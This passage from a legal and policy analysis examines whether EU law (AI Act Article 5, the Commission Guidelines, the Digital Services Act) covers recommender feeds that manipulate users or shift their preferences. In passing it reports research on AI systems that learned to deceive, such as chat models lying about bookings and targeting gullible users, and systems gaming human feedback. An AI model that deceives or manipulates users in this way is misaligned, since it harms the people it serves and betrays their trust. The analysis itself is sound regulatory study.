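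| Intent | Used "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion is the objective or the effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Test of distortion | None | None | Less able to make an informed decision, and so decides differently | As Parliament |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Harm to groups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
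| Vulnerabilities in 5(1)(b) | Age, disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, personality traits | As Council |

The change on intent matters most for Russell's argument. Under the Commission's wording, a feed that learned by trial and error to change its users would not have been banned unless someone had meant it to distort their behaviour. The Council removed that requirement by adding "the effect of". It also added social and economic vulnerability. The Future of Privacy Forum credits this extension to Parliament, but the Council had adopted it six months earlier.

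Parliament broadened the harm requirement by dropping the restriction to physical and psychological harm, so that it also covered financial loss, but narrowed it by requiring the harm to be significant. A system that caused mild distress could have violated the Commission's version of the ban but would not violate the final one.

Article 5's distortion test closely follows the one in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer protection law. The directive concerns decisions about buying and selling, but the AI Act covers decisions of any kind, which could include whom to vote for or whether to keep scrolling.

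Manipulation was less contested than some other parts of Article 5. By late November 2023, the negotiators had provisionally agreed on both points but were still arguing about software that infers people's emotions and police use of facial recognition.

### The four conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all four of these conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum sets them out:

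1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
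4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a shopping assistant learns that people buy more when it displays a false claim that an offer ends within the hour. Because of that claim, a woman signs a car loan that she would have turned down after a night's sleep, and she loses all her savings. This case probably meets all four conditions. If she had already decided to take the loan, the third condition would not be met. The fourth would not be met if the false deadline had only led her to buy a phone case. If an honest advertisement had persuaded her to take the loan, the second would probably not be met, because there would be no deceptive technique.

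A preference shift is harder to fit into this chain because the article protects people's behaviour and does not mention what they want. Suppose a man had no interest in gambling until his feed showed him entertaining clips about sports betting for a year. He now bets every weekend and has lost his rent money. His behaviour has changed, he has suffered financial harm, and without the clips he might never have placed a bet.

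The requirement about an informed decision is hard to meet because the user knows the odds when he places a bet and wants to take them. A regulator would have to argue that the feed impaired his ability to decide earlier, while it was forming his taste for betting. The article allows this argument, since it sets no time limit between the technique and the decision, but a year of influence is much harder to prove than a false deadline. The regulator would also need to show what the user would otherwise have done, which again requires choosing a baseline.

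artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 29*, which reproduces the law's explanation of the two bans, gives the regulator some help. The recital covers techniques that undermine a person's autonomy without her being aware of them, and also techniques that she notices but can't resist. It therefore sides with Ashton and Franklin in the dispute over whether manipulation has to be covert. It also includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", a phrase from Parliament's version that suits a gradual process like the one Russell describes.

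The recital explains significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse impact, in particular on physical or psychological health or financial interests. "In particular" allows for other kinds of harm, but the recital does not list damage to democracy. A regulator using the ban against the political effects in Russell's fifth step would have to show significant harm to particular people or to a group. Showing that a feed led someone to vote for a different party would probably not be enough alone.

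The word "purposefully" could also cause problems. The distortion only has to be an effect, but the technique has to be purposefully manipulative, and the article does not specify whose purpose counts. According to the recital, a company need not have intended the significant harm. The recital does not address whether the company must have intended the manipulation, so the Commission had to do so in its Guidelines.

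The recital also gives companies a partial excuse. It cautions against assuming that a company intended to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the AI system and the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled it. A platform might use this excuse if its users became angrier during an election, but it could hardly do so if the cause was the objective it had chosen for training its feed.

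### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The recital gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of those vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

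The text of this ban is less demanding than that of 5(1)(a) because it doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique or mention informed decisions. If a feed exploited a 13-year-old's weak impulse control to keep her watching until three in the morning, a regulator would not have to find a lie or a hidden message in it, but would still have to prove material distortion and significant harm.

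Parliament's version would have protected more people, because it included vulnerabilities from "known or predicted personality traits". This could have mattered for feeds, which adapt to each user's habits and weaknesses regardless of age or income. Parliament's wording would probably have covered a system that singled out people who seemed gullible, as the chat model trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. Under the final version of 5(1)(b), gullibility counts only if it is due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, although 5(1)(a) could still apply.

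### The high-risk category for the largest feeds

The AI Act permits high-risk systems but imposes extra duties on the companies that build and use them. The European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk. It adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

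The European Parliament's adopted text, *AI act* (2023), limits the category to systems that recommend user-posted material on social media platforms designated as very large under the Digital Services Act. TikTok's feed would have qualified, but a shop's product suggestions and Netflix's choice of series would not.

Two of the duties bear directly on Russell's argument. Parliament wanted the technical documentation of a high-risk system to include an easily understood description of its "main optimisation goal or goals", which is needed to check the first step of his argument. The company would also have had to continuously manage foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy, among other things. Neither duty mentioned changes in users' preferences, but a company that had read the research on long-horizon optimisation would have had difficulty arguing that such changes were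 unforeseeable.

A company that thought its system posed no significant risk could have tried to avoid this classification by notifying the national authority, which would have had three months to object. Platforms would presumably have done this.

The Council's version never contained the category for feeds. In the Council of the European Union's September 2023 edition of the negotiating document, that category was unresolved and had no agreed text, although the entry just above it, for systems intended to influence elections or people's votes, already did. The category for feeds was later dropped. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* that the idea came from Green members of Parliament.

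Bertuzzi also suggests that social media might still fall under the law's high-risk list, because the list covers some systems that affect access to self-employment and he considers the wording vague. The argument would presumably be that a feed affects whether people who make videos for a living can reach an audience. Even if that argument succeeded, it would protect creators' incomes rather than viewers' tastes.

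The final law relies on the Digital Services Act instead. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, AI systems built into very large platforms are subject to that act's risk-management rules. Companies that follow those rules should be presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This may explain why negotiators saw little need for a second set of duties, although the recital doesn't mention the dropped category.

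Another of Parliament's dropped proposals came closer to the subject of preference shifts. It would have required companies to make their best efforts to follow general principles for all AI systems, including one on "monitoring and assessing the long-term impacts on the individual, society and democracy". The final law mentions these principles only in a recital, which is not binding.

### What the critics asked for

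Criticism of the ban began with the Commission's draft. Zhong and colleagues cite two critiques from 2022. Matija Franklin and others found the draft ban unclear, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, thought it gave too little protection. Both suggested removing the reference to subliminal techniques from the article. Parliament kept it but added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which matter more in practice.

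Franklin wrote *Strengthening the EU AI Act* with Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman after Parliament's vote. They object that the ban protects only behaviour. Preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a recommender system that learns what people like also changes what they like. They worry especially that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. They proposed that the Act expressly prohibit AI systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort preferences.

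The final law can still cover a practice whose effects are delayed, because the recital mentions harm that builds up over time. The betting example shows a more serious gap, since the man's eventual decision is well informed under his new standards. The ban also leaves out a person whose feed has changed what she wants but who hasn't yet acted on the change. An express reference to preferences would have covered both cases, provided a regulator could prove that the feed caused the change.

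Zhong and colleagues criticised the article on psychological grounds and proposed revisions to both points. They define manipulation as distorting the process of judgement, and deception as supplying false information to it. In one example, a platform detects that a user has slight racist inclinations and keeps recommending more extreme racist posts, until he wrongly believes that most of his peers share these views. No post needs to lie about his peers, so the example fits their definition of manipulation better than their definition of deception.

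The Bluesky experiment supports this example's point about misjudged norms, but the short experiments by Liu and colleagues are evidence against the claimed effect of increasingly extreme material.

The legislature adopted few of these later recommendations. The final article still refers only to behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* recommended broadening "personality traits" to "psychological traits", but the negotiators removed the reference to traits. Both papers also recommended clear definitions of the main terms, but the law does not define "subliminal", "manipulative" or "deceptive".

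Franklin and his co-authors had more success with their criticism of Parliament's exception for approved therapeutic uses of subliminal techniques. They had warned that the EU's medicines agency did not regulate digital therapies. The article no longer contains the exception, though the recital still protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that meets medical standards.

### The case for a narrow ban

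Companies need to know in advance what a ban prohibits, especially when breaching it carries the highest maximum fine in the Act. The Council had proposed a maximum of 6.5% of annual turnover for breaches of Article 5, and the negotiators raised it to 7%. A platform can keep running a high-risk system if it reduces the risks, but it must stop a banned practice.

A ban on distorting preferences would be hard to comply with, because almost any successful product changes what people want. A coffee company's advertisements may give someone a lasting taste for espresso that costs her hundreds of euros a year. The recital states that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. If the article also covered preferences, regulators would need to distinguish the coffee advertisements from the feed that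 promoted betting, and none of the standards that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared would let them do so reliably.

The existing ban already depends on vague words such as "appreciably" and "significant", so legal certainty is not a decisive objection to covering distorted preferences. But courts and regulators have worked with a similar test of distorted decisions in consumer law since the 2005 directive, and they have no comparable experience of deciding when a preference has been distorted.

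*Strengthening the EU AI Act* tries to limit the uncertainty with the word "purposefully". If this meant the company's purpose, the rule would be fairly predictable. It would cover a platform that kept a version of its feed because tests showed that version made users fonder of gambling. But it would miss Russell's main case, in which nobody at the company wants or notices the change. Franklin and his co-authors avoid this gap by looking for purpose in the system's own conduct. Their rule could reach the unintended case, but a company might not know its feed was breaking the law until it had retrained the system without that influence on users.

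## How the Commission reads the ban, and whether a feed can break it

Article 5 does not specify whose purpose makes a technique "purposefully manipulative". According to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an AI system's own behaviour can be enough. The ban could therefore cover the case that worries Russell most, a feed that changes its users without anyone planning it. Other passages in the guidelines make the ban much harder to use against feeds.

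The European Commission's Guidelines on prohibited AI practices aim to ensure that the law is applied consistently across the EU (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). When they came out in February 2025, the Commission had approved the text but planned to adopt it formally only after translating it, according to heise online's *AI Act in practice*. The legal website BioDiritto dates the adoption to July 2025 (*Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025), and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says all the language versions have been available since 29 July (*Prohibited practices*). Courts and authorities don't have to follow the Guidelines, but the law firm Paul, Weiss expects them to find the Guidelines persuasive (*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*).

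### Manipulation that nobody intended

The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence, alter or control someone's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Paragraph 69 of the February text applies this to AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission says a system might learn to do this from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, citing the 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues. It adds that a system may instead have "gamed" reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The chat models that Williams and colleagues trained did this when they learned to lie about bookings.

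A feed learns mainly from clicks and watch time, so neither example fits it perfectly. Paragraph 73, on deceptive techniques, comes closer. The Commission writes there that a system may learn to deceive, for instance through reinforcement learning, simply because deception improves its performance at the task its developers gave it. Russell makes the same claim about changing people's preferences in his third step. The paragraph concerns false or misleading information, but the Commission treats unintended deception and unintended manipulation alike, so a regulator could extend the reasoning to a feed.

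The Commission also interprets the word "objective" broadly. The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives that nobody programmed. If no objective can be found, the effect of distorting behaviour is enough.

If manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", however, the Commission does not regard the system as using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". Its closest example is a chatbot that sometimes makes up facts, a technical flaw that does not help the chatbot achieve its goal.

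If that is the right test, the difference between the strong and weak readings of Russell's argument matters in law. Suppose two feeds both make their users fonder of angry politics, and engineers retrain each without that influence, as in the test of Russell's third step. The first feed then recommends different clips, while the second recommends the same ones. The first feed's manipulation was therefore not incidental. The company behind the second could argue that any change in its users was a side effect, but that defence would fail if the company had ignored a likely and serious harm.

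The Commission's suggested precautions include explaining how the system works, giving users control over it, complying with other laws and following industry standards. Article 5 itself contains no exception for incidental manipulation, so a court could reject that excuse. Or it could decide that "purposefully" requires a human purpose after all.

### Opinions, values and informed decisions

The article protects people's behaviour, but the Commission also considers what happens in their minds beforehand. It says subliminal techniques can influence "value- and opinion-formation" without a person's awareness. Its explanation of an appreciably impaired decision includes interference with how people form opinions and beliefs.

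This brings the ban closer to covering preference shifts, since a person's values are part of what they want. But it doesn't close the gap that Franklin and his co-authors identified, because the passage about values concerns only subliminal techniques, and under any part of the ban a changed opinion still has to lead to some behaviour or decision.

Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are traditional, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, but two are more relevant to feeds. Misdirection draws attention to some things so that a person misses others. "Temporal manipulation" alters a person's sense of time and causes impatience and dependence. An endless feed that makes an hour seem like ten minutes might qualify as temporal manipulation, though the Commission does not give that example.

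The definition of an informed decision is more promising for a regulator. It requires a person to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and the possible effects of the AI system on her behaviour. The man whose feed gave him a taste for betting knew the odds, but he may not have known that a year of entertaining clips had made him want to bet. By this definition, his decision may not have been informed.

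That argument alone would make nearly every decision people took after scrolling count as uninformed, because few people know how their feeds affect them. The Commission therefore also requires a substantial reduction in a person's ability to decide for themselves, beyond what lawful persuasion would cause. The regulator would have to show both that the man didn't understand the clips' influence and how they weakened his judgement.

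### The average person

The Commission bases its test of material distortion on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under that directive, authorities assess how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. This is a legal benchmark, so authorities decide how a typical person would react and may use behavioural research to do so. They have to find only that the practice is likely to change decisions, not that it influenced a particular percentage of customers. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the choice.

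In *Compass Banca*, a November 2024 judgment that the Commission cites, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A platform therefore can't defend a feed that exploits a common weakness by arguing that a sensible adult would have stopped scrolling.

Under the AI Act, the average person means the average member of the group that the system targets. This is hard to apply to personalised feeds, because each user sees something different. Suppose a feed learns that one user in fifty lingers on gambling clips, and fills only those users' screens with them. The average user would notice nothing. The chat model that Williams and colleagues trained similarly singled out a small minority of simulated users.

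The Commission says that if assessing the effect on an average person is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly tailored, an authority can examine the effect on specific individuals instead. The authority would then need evidence about those individuals, whose decisions may have many other causes.

The ban also requires a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Commission would judge this objectively from existing science and the system's known effects in real life. The harm need not have happened yet. Its timing does not matter either, for instance when a system encourages addiction-like behaviour, so slow changes can count. The recital excuses outside causes, and the Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in her private life.

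Platforms hold much of the evidence for a causal link. The Commission writes that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but it does not say whether opacity should count in favour of the regulator or the platform. If it counted in the platform's favour, platforms would have less reason to measure how their feeds affect people.

### How serious the harm has to be

The Commission largely follows the recital on the types of harm, adding that psychological harm may not be obvious at first and can have long-lasting effects. Its example of one harm leading to another is addictive design, where compulsive use causes anxiety or depression, which then cause insomnia and other physical problems.

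An authority would decide whether harm is significant by considering its severity, its context, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Bruises or temporary discomfort would usually not be enough for adults. Cumulative effects also count, so an effect that wears off quickly might be significant if it happened often.

Damage to society counts mainly when it accompanies harm to individuals. The Commission wants authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". In the experiment on X, people who switched to the ranked feed became slightly more conservative. Moving 100 million people that far might change an election, but if nobody experienced more than a slight change of opinion, it would be difficult to call this significant harm under Article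 5.

Paragraph 57 gives companies a further argument in doubtful cases. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines and the bans concern the most serious interference with other people's freedoms. This makes it risky for an authority to bring a case that combines a speculative technique, a modest distortion and an indirect harm. The broad reading of intent, which the Commission sets out explicitly, still applies.

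### Persuasion, advertising and companions

Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The Commission describes it as open about its aims, respectful of a person's ability to choose, and supported by accurate information. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent can also matter, so a language-learning program may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

The European Commission addresses recommender systems most directly in this part of its text, where it says a system that makes personalised recommendations "based on transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls" is engaging in persuasion. Many platforms would say this describes their feeds.

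The example takes user preferences as given, although Russell argues that the feed may have changed them. Bob, the hypothetical user who became a conspiracy theorist, ends up receiving nothing but conspiracy theories, but by then the feed is following his preferences. The Commission doesn't explain how transparent an algorithm has to be. X has published code for its feed, but no user could work out from it how her tastes will change over the next year. It is also unclear whether a control counts if hardly anyone uses it, as happened with the YouTube extension in the group whose members had to remember to update their wishes.

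The table lists the Commission's main examples for feeds and related products. Those in the middle column would break the ban only if they met all its other conditions.

| Product | Examples of manipulation or exploitation | Examples outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | None that names a recommender system | Personalised recommendations with transparency and controls; a music service that matches songs to moods but limits depressive ones |
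| Advertising | Secretly reading people's emotions to offer dearer products when they are most likely to buy; aiming predatory loans at poor postcodes | Personalising advertisements by preference, without manipulative techniques |
| Games | Giving children unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play | Games that do not seriously harm children |
| Companion chatbots | Making users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | A human-like companion that is more engaging but doesn't cause unhealthy dependence |

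The music service is the most useful of these examples for judging feeds. It infers its users' moods and adapts to them, yet the Commission does not expect significant harm, partly because the service avoids playing too many depressing songs. A video platform could take a similar precaution with clips about self-harm or extreme dieting. A platform that knew about the danger and did nothing would find it harder to rely on this example.

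For political advertising, the Commission refers to a separate law that requires companies to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them. The law also prohibits targeting anyone at least a year below the voting age. Following it helps keep an advertisement within lawful persuasion, but an extreme video that reaches the same voter through ordinary recommendation may not be an advertisement.

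People talk to companion chatbots as they would to a friend or partner. The Commission accepts that these chatbots may imitate human feelings and hold users' attention. The danger is emotional dependence, especially for children, who form attachments to AI more easily and may get a distorted idea of real relationships. In the most serious example, an adult's or child's dependence on a companion chatbot contributes to suicide or violence against others.

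A lonely adult has less protection than a child. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it, so exploiting loneliness doesn't fall under 5(1)(b). It may still fall under 5(1)(a), but an authority would have to prove that a chatbot used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that provide general-purpose chatbots are also responsible for preventing foreseeable manipulation, for example through safer design, restrictions on use and better information.

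The Commission distinguishes addictive or exploitative design from legitimate efforts to increase engagement, which respect people's autonomy and children's safety and do not cause significant harm. Optimising for engagement is therefore not a breach in itself. A regulator has to look at how a company increases engagement and how this affects users.

### An adult whose feed drifts towards extreme politics

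Suppose a 45-year-old electrician joins a video platform for repair tips. Over 18 months, the share of extreme political clips in his feed grows from almost zero to a third. He comes to believe his country's elections are rigged, stops speaking to his sister, and votes for a party he used to despise.

The first condition of Article 5(1)(a) is easily met, because the platform provides and uses an AI system.

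The second depends on how the system selected the clips. The Commission's example of personalised manipulation, which exploits a person's vulnerabilities, would fit a feed that had learned to frighten the electrician because fear kept him watching. To prove that the feed had done this, an authority would need ranking logs, A/B test results and, ideally, a version of the system retrained without an incentive to change him. The platform would reply that it recommended what he watched, gave him controls and never planned to influence his politics. Without evidence from inside the company, the platform would probably win on this point.

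The third condition requires evidence that the feed weakened his ability to decide, and a change in his opinions isn't enough. The small or undetectable effects in most of the political experiments would help the platform. The Bluesky experiment may be more useful to the authority than the studies of polarisation, because ranking by engagement made people worse at judging social norms. A man who wrongly thinks nearly everyone shares his suspicions is missing information that matters to his decision. The authority would still have to connect that mistake to his vote and show that he would probably have voted differently with another feed.

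Even if it managed this, the case would probably fail on the fourth condition. Voting for a different party isn't a significant harm to the voter, and a family quarrel is unlikely to qualify unless it is part of a serious decline in his mental health.

The result could be different if the electrician attacked a polling official. Harm to another person counts, and the Commission regards incitement to violence as serious enough. The authority would need evidence that the clips contributed to the attack and that the company could have foreseen such harm, perhaps from its own research or earlier incidents. The company would point to other influences, such as his friends, other reading and personal circumstances. The authority would not have to prove the causal link with certainty, but it would have to show more than that he watched the clips before the attack.

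The authority might be able to use Article 5(1)(b) instead if he was unemployed or heavily in debt, since the Commission accepts that such temporary circumstances can count as a specific social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views. The authority would not need to identify a manipulative technique, but it would have to show that the feed exploited a vulnerability due to his situation, and a general sense of grievance would not be enough.

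### A teenager whose feed fills with weight-loss videos

Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches a few videos about healthy recipes. Within three months, most of her feed is about losing weight. She starts skipping meals, and by the end of the year she is in hospital with an eating disorder.

Her case fits 5(1)(b) much better than the electrician's fits 5(1)(a). The Commission describes children as impressionable, inclined towards instant gratification and less able to resist techniques that keep them dependent on a service. It mentions systems that target young users with addictive reinforcement, meaning rewards timed to bring people back, and lists body dissatisfaction, eating disorders and self-harm among the possible results. One study it cites is about adolescents' use of social media, so its concern evidently extends beyond games and chatbots.

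The harm would therefore qualify. The Commission also recommends precaution for children, because a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for them. An authority could act before the girl was hospitalised if such harm was already reasonably likely.

Distortion is easier to establish too, since Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof that someone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission says this is because children are less able to make such decisions. The authority would still need evidence that the feed could substantially change a typical 14-year-old's behaviour. Long viewing sessions might be enough, but to prove harm from dieting, the authority would also have to connect the videos with skipped meals. Researchers could hardly assign healthy girls to watch more weight-loss videos, but they could test whether showing fewer improves the eating habits of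 girls who already see many.

The platform's best defence against the charge of exploitation is that its system treats all users alike and would have shown the same videos to a 35-year-old who watched the same recipes. The Commission advises applying 5(1)(a) when a practice works regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, and 5(1)(b) when it targets a vulnerable group or aims to exploit its weaknesses. If the defence succeeded, the authority would have to show under 5(1)(a) that the platform used manipulative techniques and impaired users' ability to make informed decisions, though it could still consider the particular effects on teenagers.

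A weakness in the argument is that the same rule can exploit some people more than others. If a feed shows people more of whatever holds their attention, and teenage girls find videos about thinness especially hard to stop watching, the feed makes use of a vulnerability related to their age. The Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, so the code doesn't have to target girls explicitly.

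The company's knowledge would probably decide the matter. The Commission excuses a system that accidentally disadvantages poor users because of biased data, but not if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, yet does not correct it. An authority could apply similar reasoning to the girl's case. It would look for internal studies of teenage users, complaints from parents, and tests in which the company rejected a safer feed because it reduced engagement. It could also run scripted accounts with different stated ages. If accounts with a stated age of 14 received more extreme dieting videos than adult accounts with the same viewing habits, that would refute the claim of equal treatment.

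With evidence of this kind, a feed could break the ban as the Commission interprets it, even if the girl's tastes had not changed. She may have wanted to lose weight before she joined, in which case the feed exploited an existing wish. If the feed created the wish, the authority would have an additional argument, because the Commission recognises that manipulation can shape children's values and beliefs, but the authority would also have to prove that the feed created it.

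### Where the Guidelines leave the scholarly dispute

The main academic criticisms of Article 5 predate the Guidelines, and the Commission's reading answers some of them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* recommended looking for purpose in how a system behaves, and the Commission does this when it accepts that software can learn to manipulate people on its own. Zhong and colleagues wanted definitions of manipulation and deception. The Commission now defines both, and its definition of deception as false or misleading information is close to theirs.

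The papers' broader concern remains. Both argued that the ban should protect how people form preferences or judgements, but the Commission reads it as protecting these only where they affect behaviour and lead to significant harm. Someone who shares the papers' view would regard the electrician's changed beliefs as a wrong in their own right, even if he never attacked anyone.

The harm requirement is practical because regulators usually don't have to decide whether new politics like the electrician's are authentic, a question that none of the standards compared by Carroll, Foote and colleagues could settle reliably. But it also excludes from the ban some changes that the person would once have strongly opposed.

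### The amendments of 2026 and the enforcement record

The legislature amended Article 5 in 2026 but left 5(1)(a) and 5(1)(b) unchanged. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

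The new bans are easier to apply than those on manipulation because an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour was distorted or that significant harm followed. A provider can be liable even if it never intended its system to produce such images, as long as they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company that uses someone else's system is liable only if it uses it to produce such images.

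Under a similar rule for feeds, an investigator would ask whether harmful changes in users were a foreseeable result of the training and whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. That would avoid arguments about the word "purposefully", but it would not make the changes easier to recognise. An investigator can see a forged intimate image directly, but to recognise a change in what a user wants, they have to reconstruct what the user would have wanted with a different feed.

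A year after the first Article 5 bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action. On 31 July 2026, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement that enforcement of the bans on manipulation and exploitation would begin on 2 August. For very large platforms, supervision moved to the AI Office at the same time.

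Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the AI Office can act on a complaint before opening a formal investigation. Under the EU's amending law, the Office has five years to impose sanctions, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. The time limit therefore can't expire while a practice continues, even if the practice affects users slowly.

The Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company cooperate with an investigation or obey a decision. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover, or about EUR 13.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of EUR 100 billion. The Office must publish any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding, including the company's name and any penalty. The first such decision about a feed would show how far the Office will take the Commission's broad reading of intent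 when the evidence of harm is disputed.

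## What the Digital Services Act requires of recommender systems

The Digital Services Act allows a platform to train its feed to maximise engagement. No article prohibits that aim or mentions changes in what users want. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the term "addictive design" does not appear in the text either. The Act requires platforms to explain their ranking, and requires the largest ones to offer an alternative to it, assess what harm their feeds do and reduce that harm.

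Under Article 5 of the AI Act, an authority must prove distorted behaviour, significant harm, and either a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability. Under the Digital Services Act, however, it can punish a very large platform for failing to look for a danger or doing too little about it, even if nobody can identify a person the feed harmed.

The table lists the duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) that matter most for feeds.

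| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Steps of Russell's argument it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | All platforms except small companies | Avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces | 2, if ranking counts as part of the interface |
| 27 | All platforms except small companies | Disclose the main ranking parameters and let users switch between any options | 1, by showing what the ranking counts |
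| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer a feed without profiling | 3, by withholding data about the user |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 5 directly, and 1 to 3 if the remedy is a different design |
| 37 | Very large platforms | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Any, by checking the platform's evidence |
| 40 | Very large platforms | Give data to regulators and researchers | 2 to 4, by letting outsiders test them |

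### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 bars platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call such tricks dark patterns, and a typical one is a bright "accept" button beside a "decline" link in pale grey. Recital 67 includes designs that distort choices without anyone intending it, and the article does not require significant harm. In both respects, Article 25 is easier to breach than the AI Act's ban.

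The second paragraph of Article 25 exempts practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A platform's dealings with consumers are mostly commercial practices, and a personalised feed uses personal data. Article 25 therefore prohibits little if "covered" means within the scope of those laws, but much more if it means only practices they already forbid. The Digital Fairness Act would close this gap.

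It is also doubtful whether the choice of clips in a feed is part of the "interface". *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) takes a broad view, citing recital 67 to argue that platforms' design choices can distort users' autonomy. A platform would answer that Article 25 is about buttons, menus and defaults. The Commission's first fine under the Act, EUR 120 million against X in December 2025, did not settle the point. The part based on Article 25 concerned X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which misled users about whether X had verified an account.

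### What platforms disclose about their ranking

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions why users see what they see. They must state in plain language the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the article as a baseline of transparency for users.

TikTok describes its criteria in a report for the first half of 2025, published on disinfocode.eu, the website of the EU's code on disinformation. Its feed uses three kinds of information: how the user and similar people have interacted with videos, details of each video such as its sounds and hashtags, and details of the user such as language and location. TikTok says that for many users, time spent watching a video generally carries more weight than other factors.

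That supports the first step of Russell's argument, but less firmly than it seems. TikTok is describing what its software uses to predict a person's interests. The company could use watch time as an input while rewarding the system for something else, such as bringing the user back next week. Franck and Peitz, writing about competition law, describe the same "inferential gap" between a platform's design levers and its objectives. Someone who reads TikTok's explanation still can't tell how much weight watch time gets, over what period the system is trained to optimise, or which versions of the feed TikTok kept after A/B tests. The European Parliament's abandoned proposal for the AI Act would have addressed this gap more directly by requiring the largest platforms to document their main optimisation goals.

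### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Where users have several options, Article 27(3) requires platforms to let them switch at any time, directly and easily, from the part of the service where the ranking happens. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued in a complaint against YouTube that this rule also covers the option without profiling, because Article 38 applies "in addition to" Article 27. On that reading, a platform that hides the option deep in its settings would be in breach.

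The option weakens Russell's third step for users who choose it, because a system that knows nothing about a user can't learn which clips would change her in particular. But the ranking still depends on other people's engagement. When a TikTok user turns personalisation off, the feed shows videos that are popular in her region and internationally. Switching also doesn't undo an earlier preference shift. In the experiment on X, people who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts.

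It is hard to establish how many people turn personalisation off. TikTok reports that in the first half of 2025, 4.2 million EU users filtered out words or hashtags, and users refreshed their feeds 3.2 million times. It also reports a figure of 61.2 million for the "not interested" button, but its text describes this as clicks and its table as users. It gives no figure for people who turned personalisation off. The Commission seems to lack this number too. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025, two years after the first very large platforms had to comply, the Commission invited bids from outside experts to help it learn how often users change these settings.

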